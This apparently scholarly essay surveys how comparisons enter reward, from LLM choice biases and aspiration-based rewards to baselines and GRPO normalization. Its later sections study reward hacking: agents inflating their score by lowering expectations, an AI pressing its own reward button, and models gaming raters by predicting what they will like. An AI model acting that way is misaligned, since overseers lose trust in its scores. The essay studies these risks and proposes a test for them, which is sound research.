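Language models might prefer relatively good options because they imitate people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies of equal value, and said that people preferred 11 units of one to 12 of the other. When the models then chose between a lottery and a sure payment, they favoured sure payments in the currency people preferred, though less strongly when the payment was worth half as much as the lottery. The models copied people's choice of currency even when it didn't reveal a preference for that currency, as when people took 12 units of one over 11 of the other.

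This experiment shows that models copy human behaviour described in the prompt. The slot-machine prompts described no human choices, so any imitation there must have come from training. Gemma's bias fits this explanation, since the model had learned only from text.

If the bias comes from imitating people, newer assistants may show less of it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the choices of 208,021 people in psychological experiments. Models further trained as assistants predicted human choices less well than the text-prediction models they came from. The average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still small. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that seven models released in 2025 or later showed the opposite of the human pattern on four biases, which simple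 imitation would not predict.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models learning from experience made roughly the same overall choices as people, but for a different reason. The models relied heavily on the most recent outcomes.

Alternatively, the models may compare numbers that appear close together. Putting each outcome on its own line nearly removed GPT-4-Turbo's bias, which supports this idea, but had little effect on Llama-2-70B. The two payoffs from a round were still on neighbouring lines, so distance alone cannot explain GPT-4-Turbo's improvement. Placing them in the same sentence, under the same round number, may have mattered more. Explicit comparisons offer an even simpler cue, because the word "more" usually follows the 18-dollar machine's payoff and "less" usually follows the 33-dollar machine's. A model that relied on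 these words would choose 18 dollars over 33. The researchers did not separately test the effects of the words and the stated differences.

The prompt that asked for expected payoffs gives the best evidence for a third explanation, that the models were taking a shortcut. Without that prompt, they had to answer immediately and could easily choose the machine that usually won its round. With it, they wrote an estimate in dollars for each machine and then only had to pick the larger number. The absolute values were available in both cases, and the error lay in how the models used them.

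More reasoning does not necessarily remove every effect of context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models were more willing to choose a premium product when a prompt presented the purchase as being for pleasure rather than usefulness. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were consistently less sensitive to the context. But this result may not apply to choices between slot machines, because a model can calculate their average payoffs, while a shopper's choice between price and quality has no single correct answer.

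A current model that reasons before it answers would probably choose 21 dollars over 18, though this is a prediction. The bias is more likely to persist in agents that must answer immediately, or whose records include only which option did better, not the amounts. In the second case, reasoning cannot recover the absolute values because they are not in the prompt.

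## Reward functions that include expectation and comparison

In the experiments on people and language models, the comparison arose in the learner and often led to worse choices. A designer can also write a comparison into the reward, hoping that the agent will learn faster. To judge whether this works, the designer needs a measure of success that excludes the comparison.

### Separate rewards for the designer and the agent

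Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed such a measure. In their optimal-reward framework, a fitness function F scores the agent's whole history, h. The agent learns from a separate reward function, r. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

In one of their simulations, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave fixed rewards for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalized thirst although the fitness function did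 not. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04.

A reward that differs from the fitness function can help because the agent is limited. If the agent could work out the best policy at once, the designer could simply give it the fitness function. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

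### Adding expectation and aspiration

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used this framework to ask whether habituation and comparison could help an agent learn. They call the designer's measure the objective reward and the agent's the subjective reward. Their agents learn from the subjective reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the objective reward. The second term subtracts Q, the agent's current estimate for the action it took, so a reward counts for less once the agent expects it. The third term subtracts an aspiration level, ρ, which the designer chooses. Each weight is between 0 and 1.

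The main experiments used a 7 × 7 grid with walls. The agent received an objective reward of 1 at the food, −1 on poisoned squares and 0 elsewhere. The researchers searched over 1,330 combinations of weights and a range of aspiration levels. They scored each agent by its total objective reward, averaged over 100 layouts. The table shows the best agent of each kind.

| Task | Objective reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
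|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each visit to the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Adding the comparison term doubled the total in the second task and tripled it in the third. Adding only the expectation term helped much less, and mainly when the food moved. On a 13 × 13 grid, where food was harder to find, agents without the comparison term earned little. Agents with only the comparison term earned 103, and those with both terms earned 130.

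The researchers tuned each agent's settings on the same layouts they used for the final scores. This favours reward functions with more settings, but it is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

### Why the final ranking survives

The calculations below start from the formula for f but, apart from the value estimates credited to the paper, are original. In a one-step task in which an option always pays r, the estimate Q stops changing when it equals f:

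Q = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ − w₂Q

Collecting the terms in Q gives

Q = [(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ]/(1 + w₂)

If all three weights are 0.5 and the aspiration level ρ is 24, an option worth 18 gets an estimate of 10 and an option worth 21 gets an estimate of 13. Each estimate is the option's reward times the same positive number, minus the same amount, so the options stay in the same order however high the aspiration level is.

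Comparing rewards with an aspiration level affects an agent's behavior before its value estimates settle. Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares that has food in the last one. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the agent receives −0.95 on the empty first square. Its estimate for the next square is still 0, so it moves on. An agent that learns from objective reward receives 0 on the first square and has no reason to prefer the second, so it wanders until it finds the food by chance.

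High starting estimates can produce the same behaviour. Subtracting a constant from the reward in an endless task is potential-based shaping, which acts like a change in the starting estimates. An agent that learns only from r − ρ therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary learner whose estimates start at ρ/(1 − γ), which is 90 for ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison could not be reduced to high starting estimates, but their simulations may have used other starting values.

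The expectation term can also be rewritten as a change to an ordinary learner's settings. Rearranging the full learning rule gives an ordinary learner with

- a reward of [(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)r − w₃ρ]/(1 + w₂)
- a learning rate of α(1 + w₂)
- a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂)

This reproduces the estimates that Dubey and colleagues report for an agent with γ = 0.99 that stays at the food: 100 for objective reward alone, 5 for comparison alone with ρ = 0.95, and 1.04 for expectation and comparison together, with both weights at 1.

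These numbers help explain the results when the food moves. If α is 0.1 and the food disappears, the estimate of 5 falls to zero, the value of an untried action, after 52 more visits, and the estimate of 1.04 reaches zero after 7. The ordinary agent's estimate is still about 95 after 52 visits, so the agent leaves only when it takes a random action.

Dubey and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every agent but kept γ at 0.99. Part of the benefit of expectation may therefore come from a lower effective discount factor. Tuning γ for the ordinary agent would test this.

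### What can change the ranking

The lower discount factor can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 two steps later, with nothing afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 2.94. An agent that learns from objective reward and expectation with w₂ = 1 multiplies future reward by 0.495 per step, so the later reward is worth only 0.74 and the agent takes the immediate reward.

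An aspiration level, like any other reference point, can change the ranking if the agent can end the episode or if the level differs between contexts.

If the comparison level falls over time, an option that the agent last tried under the higher level keeps an estimate that is too low, and a greedy agent may never go back to it. If the level rises, neglected options have estimates that are too high, so the agent tries them and corrects the estimates.

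Agents with rising aspiration levels did well in the paper's experiments with ten slot machines. The best machine paid 1 on average and the others between −1 and 0.9. Over 5,000 choices, the ordinary agent earned 4,384, an agent with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 earned 4,649, and an agent whose level rose from 2 to 3.5 earned 4,796. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to rarely tried options earned 4,876, so comparing rewards with an aspiration level was not the best way to explore this stable environment.

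### Lower happiness and excessive aspirations

Dubey and colleagues treat the subjective reward as a simple measure of an agent's happiness. By this measure, the agents that earned the most were usually somewhat unhappy. The drawback was most obvious when the ten machines were nearly equal, with the best giving a reward of 1 and the others between 0.87 and 0.97. The agent with a fixed aspiration level of 3.5 earned 4,786, slightly less than the ordinary agent's 4,792. Subtracting 3.5 from each of its 5,000 rewards gives a total happiness of about −12,700.

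When the machines' average rewards changed at every step, an agent with a fixed aspiration level earned less than an agent with none (30,880 against 32,220). The agent that earned the most, 34,609, had an aspiration level that rose by 0.005 at each step, from 1.5 to about 26.5. Its happiness kept falling even as its objective reward grew.

An aspiration level that is too high for the task can also make an agent avoid food. In one version of the 13 × 13 grid, the agent returned to the start after each visit to the food. It received a small negative subjective reward at the start every time, and its estimate of the start's value kept falling. Eventually it learned to take three steps to reach the food from the square beside the food.

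Judging from the formula, this can happen because the aspiration level lowers estimates for frequently visited squares first, although in the long run it lowers every estimate by the same amount. Until the other estimates catch up, each estimate partly reflects how often the agent has visited that square. In a four-square example with a deliberately high aspiration level of 0.6, the agent had a poor policy by step 60 but had recovered the best one by step 100. On the larger grid, either adding expectation or lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through raised the average total from 132 to 145.

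A very low aspiration level makes an agent happy but ineffective. With ρ = −0.1, it receives 0.1 for standing on an empty square and may never find the food. If the agent could choose ρ, it could increase its happiness without limit by lowering it. Lowering its value estimates would also make it happier. In the example with weights of 0.5 and ρ = 24, the option worth 21 gives a subjective reward of 13 after learning. Holding Q at zero would raise this to 19.5, but the objective reward would still be 21.

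The agents in these experiments cannot do either, because the designer sets ρ and the learning rule sets Q. Dubey and colleagues suggest studying agents that learn their own aspiration levels. Such agents would need to learn these levels from objective reward, because learning them from happiness would favour low levels.

Another option is to use the aspiration level only to control exploration. *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) sets a level for each state by the formula

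βG + (1 − β) max Q(s, a)

where G is the designer's target for the return. When the agent meets the target, β is 0 and it takes the action with the highest estimate. When it falls short, β moves towards 1 and it explores more. Lowering G would make this agent stop exploring sooner, but would not increase its reward.

### Happiness as prediction error

*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) proposes the prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), as a measure of happiness. The definition leaves open whether the agent experiences anything. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) similarly treats positive errors as joy and negative errors as distress.

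Daswani and Leike give the example of an airline passenger who receives a free drink just as she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but it is much smaller than the drop in her estimate of the future, so she is unhappy. They reject reward itself as a measure of happiness because adding a constant to every reward would change the measure without changing the agent's problem.

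Daswani and Leike (2015) prove that an agent that knows its environment perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, because good and bad luck cancel. In a deterministic environment there is no luck, so the agent's happiness is zero at every step. An agent that always receives a reward of 10 and expects it is therefore no happier than one that always receives a reward of 1 and expects that.

The evidence from people does not settle whether this is a better definition than reward. In data from 17,658 people who played a gambling game on their phones, the model's predictions correlated with reported happiness at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected reward was close to zero and the two models made similar predictions.

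Maximizing prediction error can lead to different choices from maximizing reward. Suppose option A gives a reward of 10 and the agent expects 10, while option B gives 6 and the agent expects 2. The prediction error is 0 for A and +4 for B, so an agent that maximizes the error chooses B and receives 4 less reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, the errors from repeatedly choosing B are 4, 2, 1 and so on, for a total of 8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the total is 40, so this agent would benefit from learning slowly.

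The agent would benefit even more from never correcting its expectations. Suppose the reward r ranges from 0 to 10, γ is 0.9, and the agent fixes its estimate at −10 in every state. Its happiness is then r − 9 + 10, or r + 1, which is positive even when the reward is 0. Lowering the estimate to −100 raises its happiness to r + 10.

Daswani and Leike recognize this possibility and point out that such an agent would not act sensibly. If it uses the same estimate everywhere, it cannot tell good states from bad ones. Pessimism can also reduce happiness by changing the agent's behaviour. In one example, a pessimistic agent stays where its reward and happiness are both zero. A more optimistic agent accepts a loss of 1 to reach a state that gives a reward of 2 at every step, and is happy there until it has learned to expect that reward.

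### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

An agent that sets its own goals might use prediction error to decide what to try next. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that chooses a goal state, receives a reward of 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere, and learns how to reach it. It chooses the goal with the largest expected sum of discounted prediction errors. If the value estimate V̂ stays fixed during the calculation, the intermediate estimates cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving

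U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal under the agent's policy. For a given goal and starting state, V̂ is a constant, so maximizing U also maximizes V. But V̂ differs between goals, which means that each goal has its own reference point and the ranking of goals can change. Gershman intends this, because an agent that maximized value would keep returning to the nearest goal it could achieve.

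The following numbers illustrate the difference. The last column comes from a second version of the proposal, which mixes value and expected prediction error as wV + (1 − w)U, which equals V − (1 − w)V̂. The column uses w = 0.5.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Learnable | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

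Both versions choose the learnable goal. Once the agent has learned that the goal's value is 0.6, U falls to zero and the first version looks for something new. The mixed score falls to 0.3, so the second version goes back to the mastered goal, which has the highest value.

To choose this way, the agent must predict where its own estimates are too low, so it needs a better forecast of V than V̂. Gershman says that the agent must anticipate positive errors, but that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

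One of Gershman's criteria for a good way of choosing goals is that an agent should not be able to raise its score easily by deceiving itself. Gershman argues that declaring every state rewarding would not help an agent that can choose its rewards, because it would come to expect them and its prediction error would fall to zero. Slowing down learning would keep the errors large but reduce the value the agent obtains.

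The first argument holds for U but not for the mixed score. If every state gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, V and V̂ both reach 100. U is then zero, but the mixed score is 50, far higher than for any goal in the table. The difference matters only if the agent can choose reward functions broader than a single goal state, an extension that Gershman calls straightforward. He suggests in a footnote that people may differ in how much weight they put on value, and that this weight may determine how susceptible they are to self-deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure).

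Neither argument rules out raising U by expecting less. For the mastered goal, lowering V̂ from 0.9 to −10 raises U from 0 to 10.9. Even if the agent then performed badly and V fell to zero, U would still be 10. To prevent this, the learning rule has to be one that the agent cannot manipulate. A designer could also keep V̂ from going below zero, the lowest possible value here, which would limit U to at most V.

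If an agent is overconfident, V̂ is too high and U is negative, which gives the agent a reason to avoid information that would correct its estimate. Gershman relates this to findings that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and to avoid genetic testing.

Other methods let an agent learn its reward function but tie that function to an objective measure of task performance. Gershman describes this as a safeguard against reward hacking. The measure would show if an agent had only lowered its expectations, because its performance would not improve. The drawback is that the agent no longer sets its goals entirely for itself.

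## Reward normalization in training algorithms

Dubey and colleagues added a comparison to the reward to change how the agent explored. Most training algorithms instead compare rewards to make learning less noisy.

The noise is easiest to see in policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly. The classic one, REINFORCE, samples an action a and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

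r ∇log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of the action and ∇log π(a) is the direction of change that makes it more likely. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between A, which gives a reward of 9, and B, which gives 10. A single parameter sets the probability of B, and ∇log π is +0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. The update is 10 × 0.5 = 5 when the agent samples B and 9 × (−0.5) = −4.5 when it samples A. The average is +0.25, which correctly favours B, but each update is about twenty times larger than that, and half of them point the wrong way. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this high variance as a well-known limitation of REINFORCE.

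If the program first subtracts 9.5 from each reward, the update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for A, so every update equals the average.

### Baselines

The 9.5 is a baseline, a number that the program subtracts from the reward when it calculates an update. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that a baseline b adds no bias. The amount it subtracts from the average update is

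Σ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇(Σ π(a)) = b ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), and the last holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline may differ between states or prompts, but it must not depend on the sampled action. A badly chosen baseline only adds noise. With b = 100 in the example, the updates are −45 and +45.5, which still average 0.25.

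Weaver and Tao also prove that the constant baseline that minimizes variance approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In a simple three-state task, this baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at γ = 0.4 and very close to the average at γ = 0.99.

Subtracting a baseline compares a reward with what the agent usually gets, but it doesn't change the task's reward, so the best policy stays the same.

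### Running statistics, PopArt and reward centering

Other programs normalize the reward itself by subtracting a recent mean and dividing by a recent standard deviation. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, did this because their agent learned from a reward function that another part of the program was still inferring from demonstrations, so the scale of the reward kept changing. They used the latest batch of play to hold the reward's mean and standard deviation fixed. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in *TAAC*, normalized rewards with moving averages because their agent's value estimates could be temporarily too high or too low when all the rewards had the same sign.

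Tucker and colleagues justify the method by pointing out that multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the best policy. The earlier exit example is an exception, because the agent in it can end the episode.

The multiplier must also be the same for all the rewards the agent compares. Suppose a program divides each reward by the current deviation and stores the result for later learning. A reward of 10 that arrives when the deviation is 5 is stored as 2, while a reward of 20 that arrives when the deviation is 20 is stored as 1, so the agent learns to prefer the reward of 10. Storing the original rewards and normalizing them together during learning avoids this error.

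PopArt, introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), deals with a changing scale by normalizing the learning target and converting the result back. The network learns a normalized value g, and the agent's estimate in the original units is

f = σg + μ

where μ and σ are the running mean and scale. Whenever these statistics change, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that f stays the same. For example, with μ = 20 and σ = 10, an estimate of 30 corresponds to g = 1. If μ rises to 40 and σ to 20, the program changes g to −0.5, and f is still 30. The agent can therefore compare all its options in the original units, and normalization does not change their ranking.

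Some programs keep separate statistics for different value estimates, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) did in its comparisons with PopArt. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applies PopArt to agents that learn many games or tasks at once. If each task has its own scale and the program uses the normalized errors to update a shared policy, a task with rewards in the thousands no longer dominates a task with rewards below 1. This can change the policy a network learns if it is too small to do well at both tasks.

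*Return-based Scaling* also tested a nonlinear transformation of returns, sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1). A guaranteed return of 15 becomes 3. An even chance of 0 or 35 averages 17.5, but the transformed returns, 0 and 5, average 2.5. An agent that averages transformed returns would therefore choose the guaranteed 15.

Reward centering, which is meant for tasks that never end, subtracts the agent's average reward from every reward, using the same average for all states. At γ = 0.99, an average reward of 10 adds 10/(1 − γ) = 1,000 to the value of every state. If two states differ in value by 2, the network might have to distinguish 1,003 from 1,001. With centering, the values are 3 and 1. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that adding a constant to all the rewards does not change the centered values.

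*Reward Centering* (2024) proposed the method and describes its benefits as separate from those of a baseline. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested it with several algorithms and reports that, in one comparison on simulated robots, it increased the rate of reward by about 11% on average. Once the average reward has settled, the method does not change the best policy, because every state has the same reference point and the agent cannot end the task.

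### Group-relative advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains language models by comparing several responses to the same prompt. This saves the cost of a second network to estimate values. The program samples a group of G responses and gives each one an advantage, the number that replaces r in the update:

A = (R − μ)/σ

Here R is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 9 and 10, μ is 9.5 and σ is 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Rewards of −10 and −9 give the same advantages, as do rewards of 0 and 100. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

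Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In groups of eight, the advantages are as follows:

| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Right answer, no division | Wrong answer, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

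In a group of eight responses, a right answer's advantage is seven times as large when it is the only right one as when seven are right. This resembles a contrast effect and comes from subtracting the group mean, since the ratio is also seven without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which a baseline must not do. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless because the reward minus the group mean, R − μ, equals (G − 1)/G times the reward minus the mean of the other responses, where G is the group size. Including the response's own reward therefore only makes each step slightly smaller.

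Division by the standard deviation does change the objective. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. With the mean subtracted, the average update is ∇p, up to a constant, so training raises the success rate. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, dividing by it gives an average update of

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2·arcsin(√p)]

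because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives another proof. It is exact only if the program uses the true mean and deviation, which a small group can only estimate.

Under the new objective, an improvement in the success rate p counts for more on very hard and very easy prompts. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to 2·arcsin(√p), while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. The objective can therefore rank two policies differently than their average success rates do. Suppose policy A solves each of two prompts 60% of the time, while policy B solves one every time and the other 15% of the time. Policy A has the higher average success rate, 60% against 57.5%, but policy B has the higher total under the arcsine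 objective, 3.94 against 3.54.

Davis and Recht point out that the two objectives have the same optimum if there is only one prompt, or if the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly. Otherwise, they say, the effect is hard to predict. They see no reason to prefer any transformation over p itself.

### The difficulty bias and its remedies

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this extra weight on easy and hard prompts, which researchers now call GRPO's difficulty bias. Even with this bias, prompts the model solves half the time produce the largest updates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, can therefore mislead when it explains the bias by saying that easy and hard prompts get larger advantages than these. In large groups, update size is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with division by the standard deviation and p(1 − p) without it, where p is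 the model's success rate on the prompt. A prompt with p = 0.5 has 2.3 times the influence of one with p = 0.05 under GRPO, and 5.3 times without the division.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the bias from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, with 64 attempts at each. Problems the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. These figures assume very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

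The shift is smaller in small groups because many groups for very easy or very hard prompts contain only correct or only incorrect answers, and these groups produce no update. For a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Across all problems, 44% of groups of eight would be entirely correct or entirely incorrect.

Three well-known variants of GRPO handle the standard deviation differently:

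- Dr. GRPO, proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, subtracts the mean and does not divide.
- RLOO subtracts the mean of the other responses, which is the same apart from the size of the step.
- DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts to replace them, but still divides.

Dr. GRPO also removes a bias towards long wrong answers. GRPO averages the update over the tokens (pieces of text) in a response, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000.

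In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts its own one-parameter model, so progress on one prompt could not affect progress on another. It therefore cannot show how a real language model would trade progress on some prompts for progress on others.

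Removing the division also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantage shrinks nearly threefold in groups of eight, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A comparison of the two methods at the same learning rate may therefore partly measure the effect of smaller updates.

Prompt difficulty still has some effect when the division by the standard deviation is dropped. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that using only groups with both right and wrong answers distorts the advantages, and that the division rescales this bias without removing it. For example, if a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, mixed groups of eight contain 15% right answers on average, so their mean overstates the model's success rate. Apart from how advantages are calculated, every rule for choosing training prompts also determines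 what GRPO maximizes, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves.

Dividing by the standard deviation can matter even for a single prompt if the reward itself depends on the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* studied a bonus for giving varied answers. The division shifted the final mix of two answers by up to 0.19, and a 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predicted mix. On a set of survey questions, however, the division made little difference.

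### Normalizing several rewards separately

Designers often combine rewards, such as one for completing a task and another for saving energy. Dividing the total by one number keeps their relative importance the same, but if the program divides each reward by its own standard deviation σ, a reward with weight w has an effective weight of w/σ, which changes whenever σ does.

The earlier action adds 5 to the task reward and incurs an energy penalty of 1, and both terms have a weight of 1. If the running deviation is 5 for the task reward and 0.5 for the energy penalty, separate normalization makes the action worth 5/5 − 1/0.5 = −1, so the agent avoids it. If energy use later becomes more variable and the penalty's deviation rises to 2, the action is worth 5/5 − 1/2 = +0.5 and the agent takes it again, even though the action's results and the designer's weights haven't changed.

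GRPO normally sums rewards before normalizing them. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that the most variable reward can then dominate, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that when rewards tend to offset each other, the standard deviation of their sum can approach zero, turning noise into large advantages. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward within the group before summing them. This preserves more distinctions between responses, but *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that responses with equal total rewards can then get different advantages.

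For example, suppose one of four responses is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. Correctness and good formatting each earn 1 point. The first three responses have the same total, so ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.58. With separate normalization, the correct response gets 0.73 and the well-formatted ones get 0.42, because correctness is rarer in this group. If good formatting earned 1.2 points, the well-formatted responses would have the higher total, but separate normalization would cancel the increase and the correct response would still get the higher advantage.

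The designer may well want correctness to take priority here. But its advantage comes from correct answers being rare, and that advantage would shrink as the model learned to give them more often.

### From a training signal to a preference

With a single reward that does not depend on the group, GRPO preserves the order of responses to the same prompt, because it subtracts the same number from all their rewards and divides the results by the same positive number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses an idealized version in which each round multiplies a reference model's probability of every correct response by one factor and of every incorrect response by another. In this version, the relative probabilities of correct responses don't change.

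The effect across prompts depends on how the model generalizes. Suppose on one prompt a plain answer earns a reward of 9 and an answer with sources earns 10. On another, a rude refusal earns −10 and a polite refusal earns −9. Training makes the plain answer less likely and the polite refusal more likely. If a third prompt allows both responses, a model that has learned only a score for each kind of response would choose the polite refusal, even though the plain answer earned 18 more.

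Removing the baseline would not prevent this mistake. If a policy has one score for each kind of response and converts those scores into probabilities, the average policy-gradient update depends only on differences between the rewards available on the same prompt. Starting from equal scores, the average update is −0.25 for the plain answer and +0.25 for the polite refusal, with or without a baseline. An agent that stored value estimates would instead learn values of 9 and −9 and choose the plain answer.

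Dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose two responses to one prompt earn rewards of 9 and 10, and two responses to another earn 0 and 10. Without the division, the response that earned 10 initially gains score ten times as fast for the second prompt as for the first, a contrast effect between equal outcomes. With the division, both gain at the same rate, but the responses that earned 9 and 0 also lose score at the same rate, although one is much better.

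Language models start with unequal scores because they have learned from text that a plain answer is usually more useful than a refusal. This knowledge may outweigh the effect of training, so the formulas alone don't determine how strongly a trained model would show the bias.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

An agent trained on comparisons may not come to care about the comparisons themselves, such as whether it outperforms an alternative. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent wants. He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

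Turner's main example is an AI that puts trash in a bin, after which a person presses a button that gives it reward. The AI's computations while it works are mostly about trash, so the reward strengthens those computations. The AI may later realize that it could press the button itself. Doing so would change its future behaviour, but it has no existing desire for reward that would make this attractive. It might even avoid the button, because if it came to seek reward, less trash would end up in the bin.

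One objection is that training selects agents that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal. He also notes that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that. He is not persuaded by proofs that learning converges on the reward-maximizing policy, because they require the agent to explore far more than a real one would. He accepts that agents may value reward to some degree, and that training on many different tasks could strengthen reward-seeking because reward is common to all of them.

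The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that limited exploration would lead an agent to value the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of human feedback. If ratings often differ slightly from good performance, an AI can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like, so training would favour that reasoning. Steve Byrnes took a middle position, arguing that an agent whose early rewards closely track the task could come to want the task, the reward or both, and that other features of training might outweigh a small gain in reward. He preferred the weaker claim that agents won't necessarily try to maximize reward.

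Christiano and Finnveden's objection is strong where the reward is a rating that the model can predict. It gives less reason to expect that GRPO would make a model want high advantages. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so no policy can raise its own average advantage. A model that learned to pursue its training signal would do better to aim for the unnormalized reward.

An experiment could address both questions. Researchers would train copies of one model to give four kinds of response, with rewards of 15, 18, 21 and 24. For half the copies, one set of prompts would allow the responses worth 15 and 18, and another set would allow those worth 21 and 24. For the other half, the pairs would be 18 with 21 and 15 with 24. Within each half, some copies would learn from the reward minus a fixed constant, some from the reward minus the group mean, and some from the full GRPO advantage,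 with learning rates adjusted to give similar step sizes. All the copies would then choose between the responses worth 18 and 21 on new prompts, without further training.

If the copies trained on the first pairing chose the 18 more often than those trained on the second, the training context would have changed the preference. If this happened equally with all three signals, normalization would not be the cause. To isolate the effect of dividing by the deviation, the researchers could repeat the test with one pair worth 9 and 10 and another worth 0 and 10, then offer a choice between the two responses worth 10.

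The researchers could test for reward-seeking by telling the trained model that the scoring program now gives its highest reward to the response that used to earn 15, while the user still wants the one that used to earn 24. A model that pursues reward should switch to the response that used to earn 15, but a model that has learned to value the task, or simply to produce certain responses, should not.

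## Contrast effects in human feedback to agents

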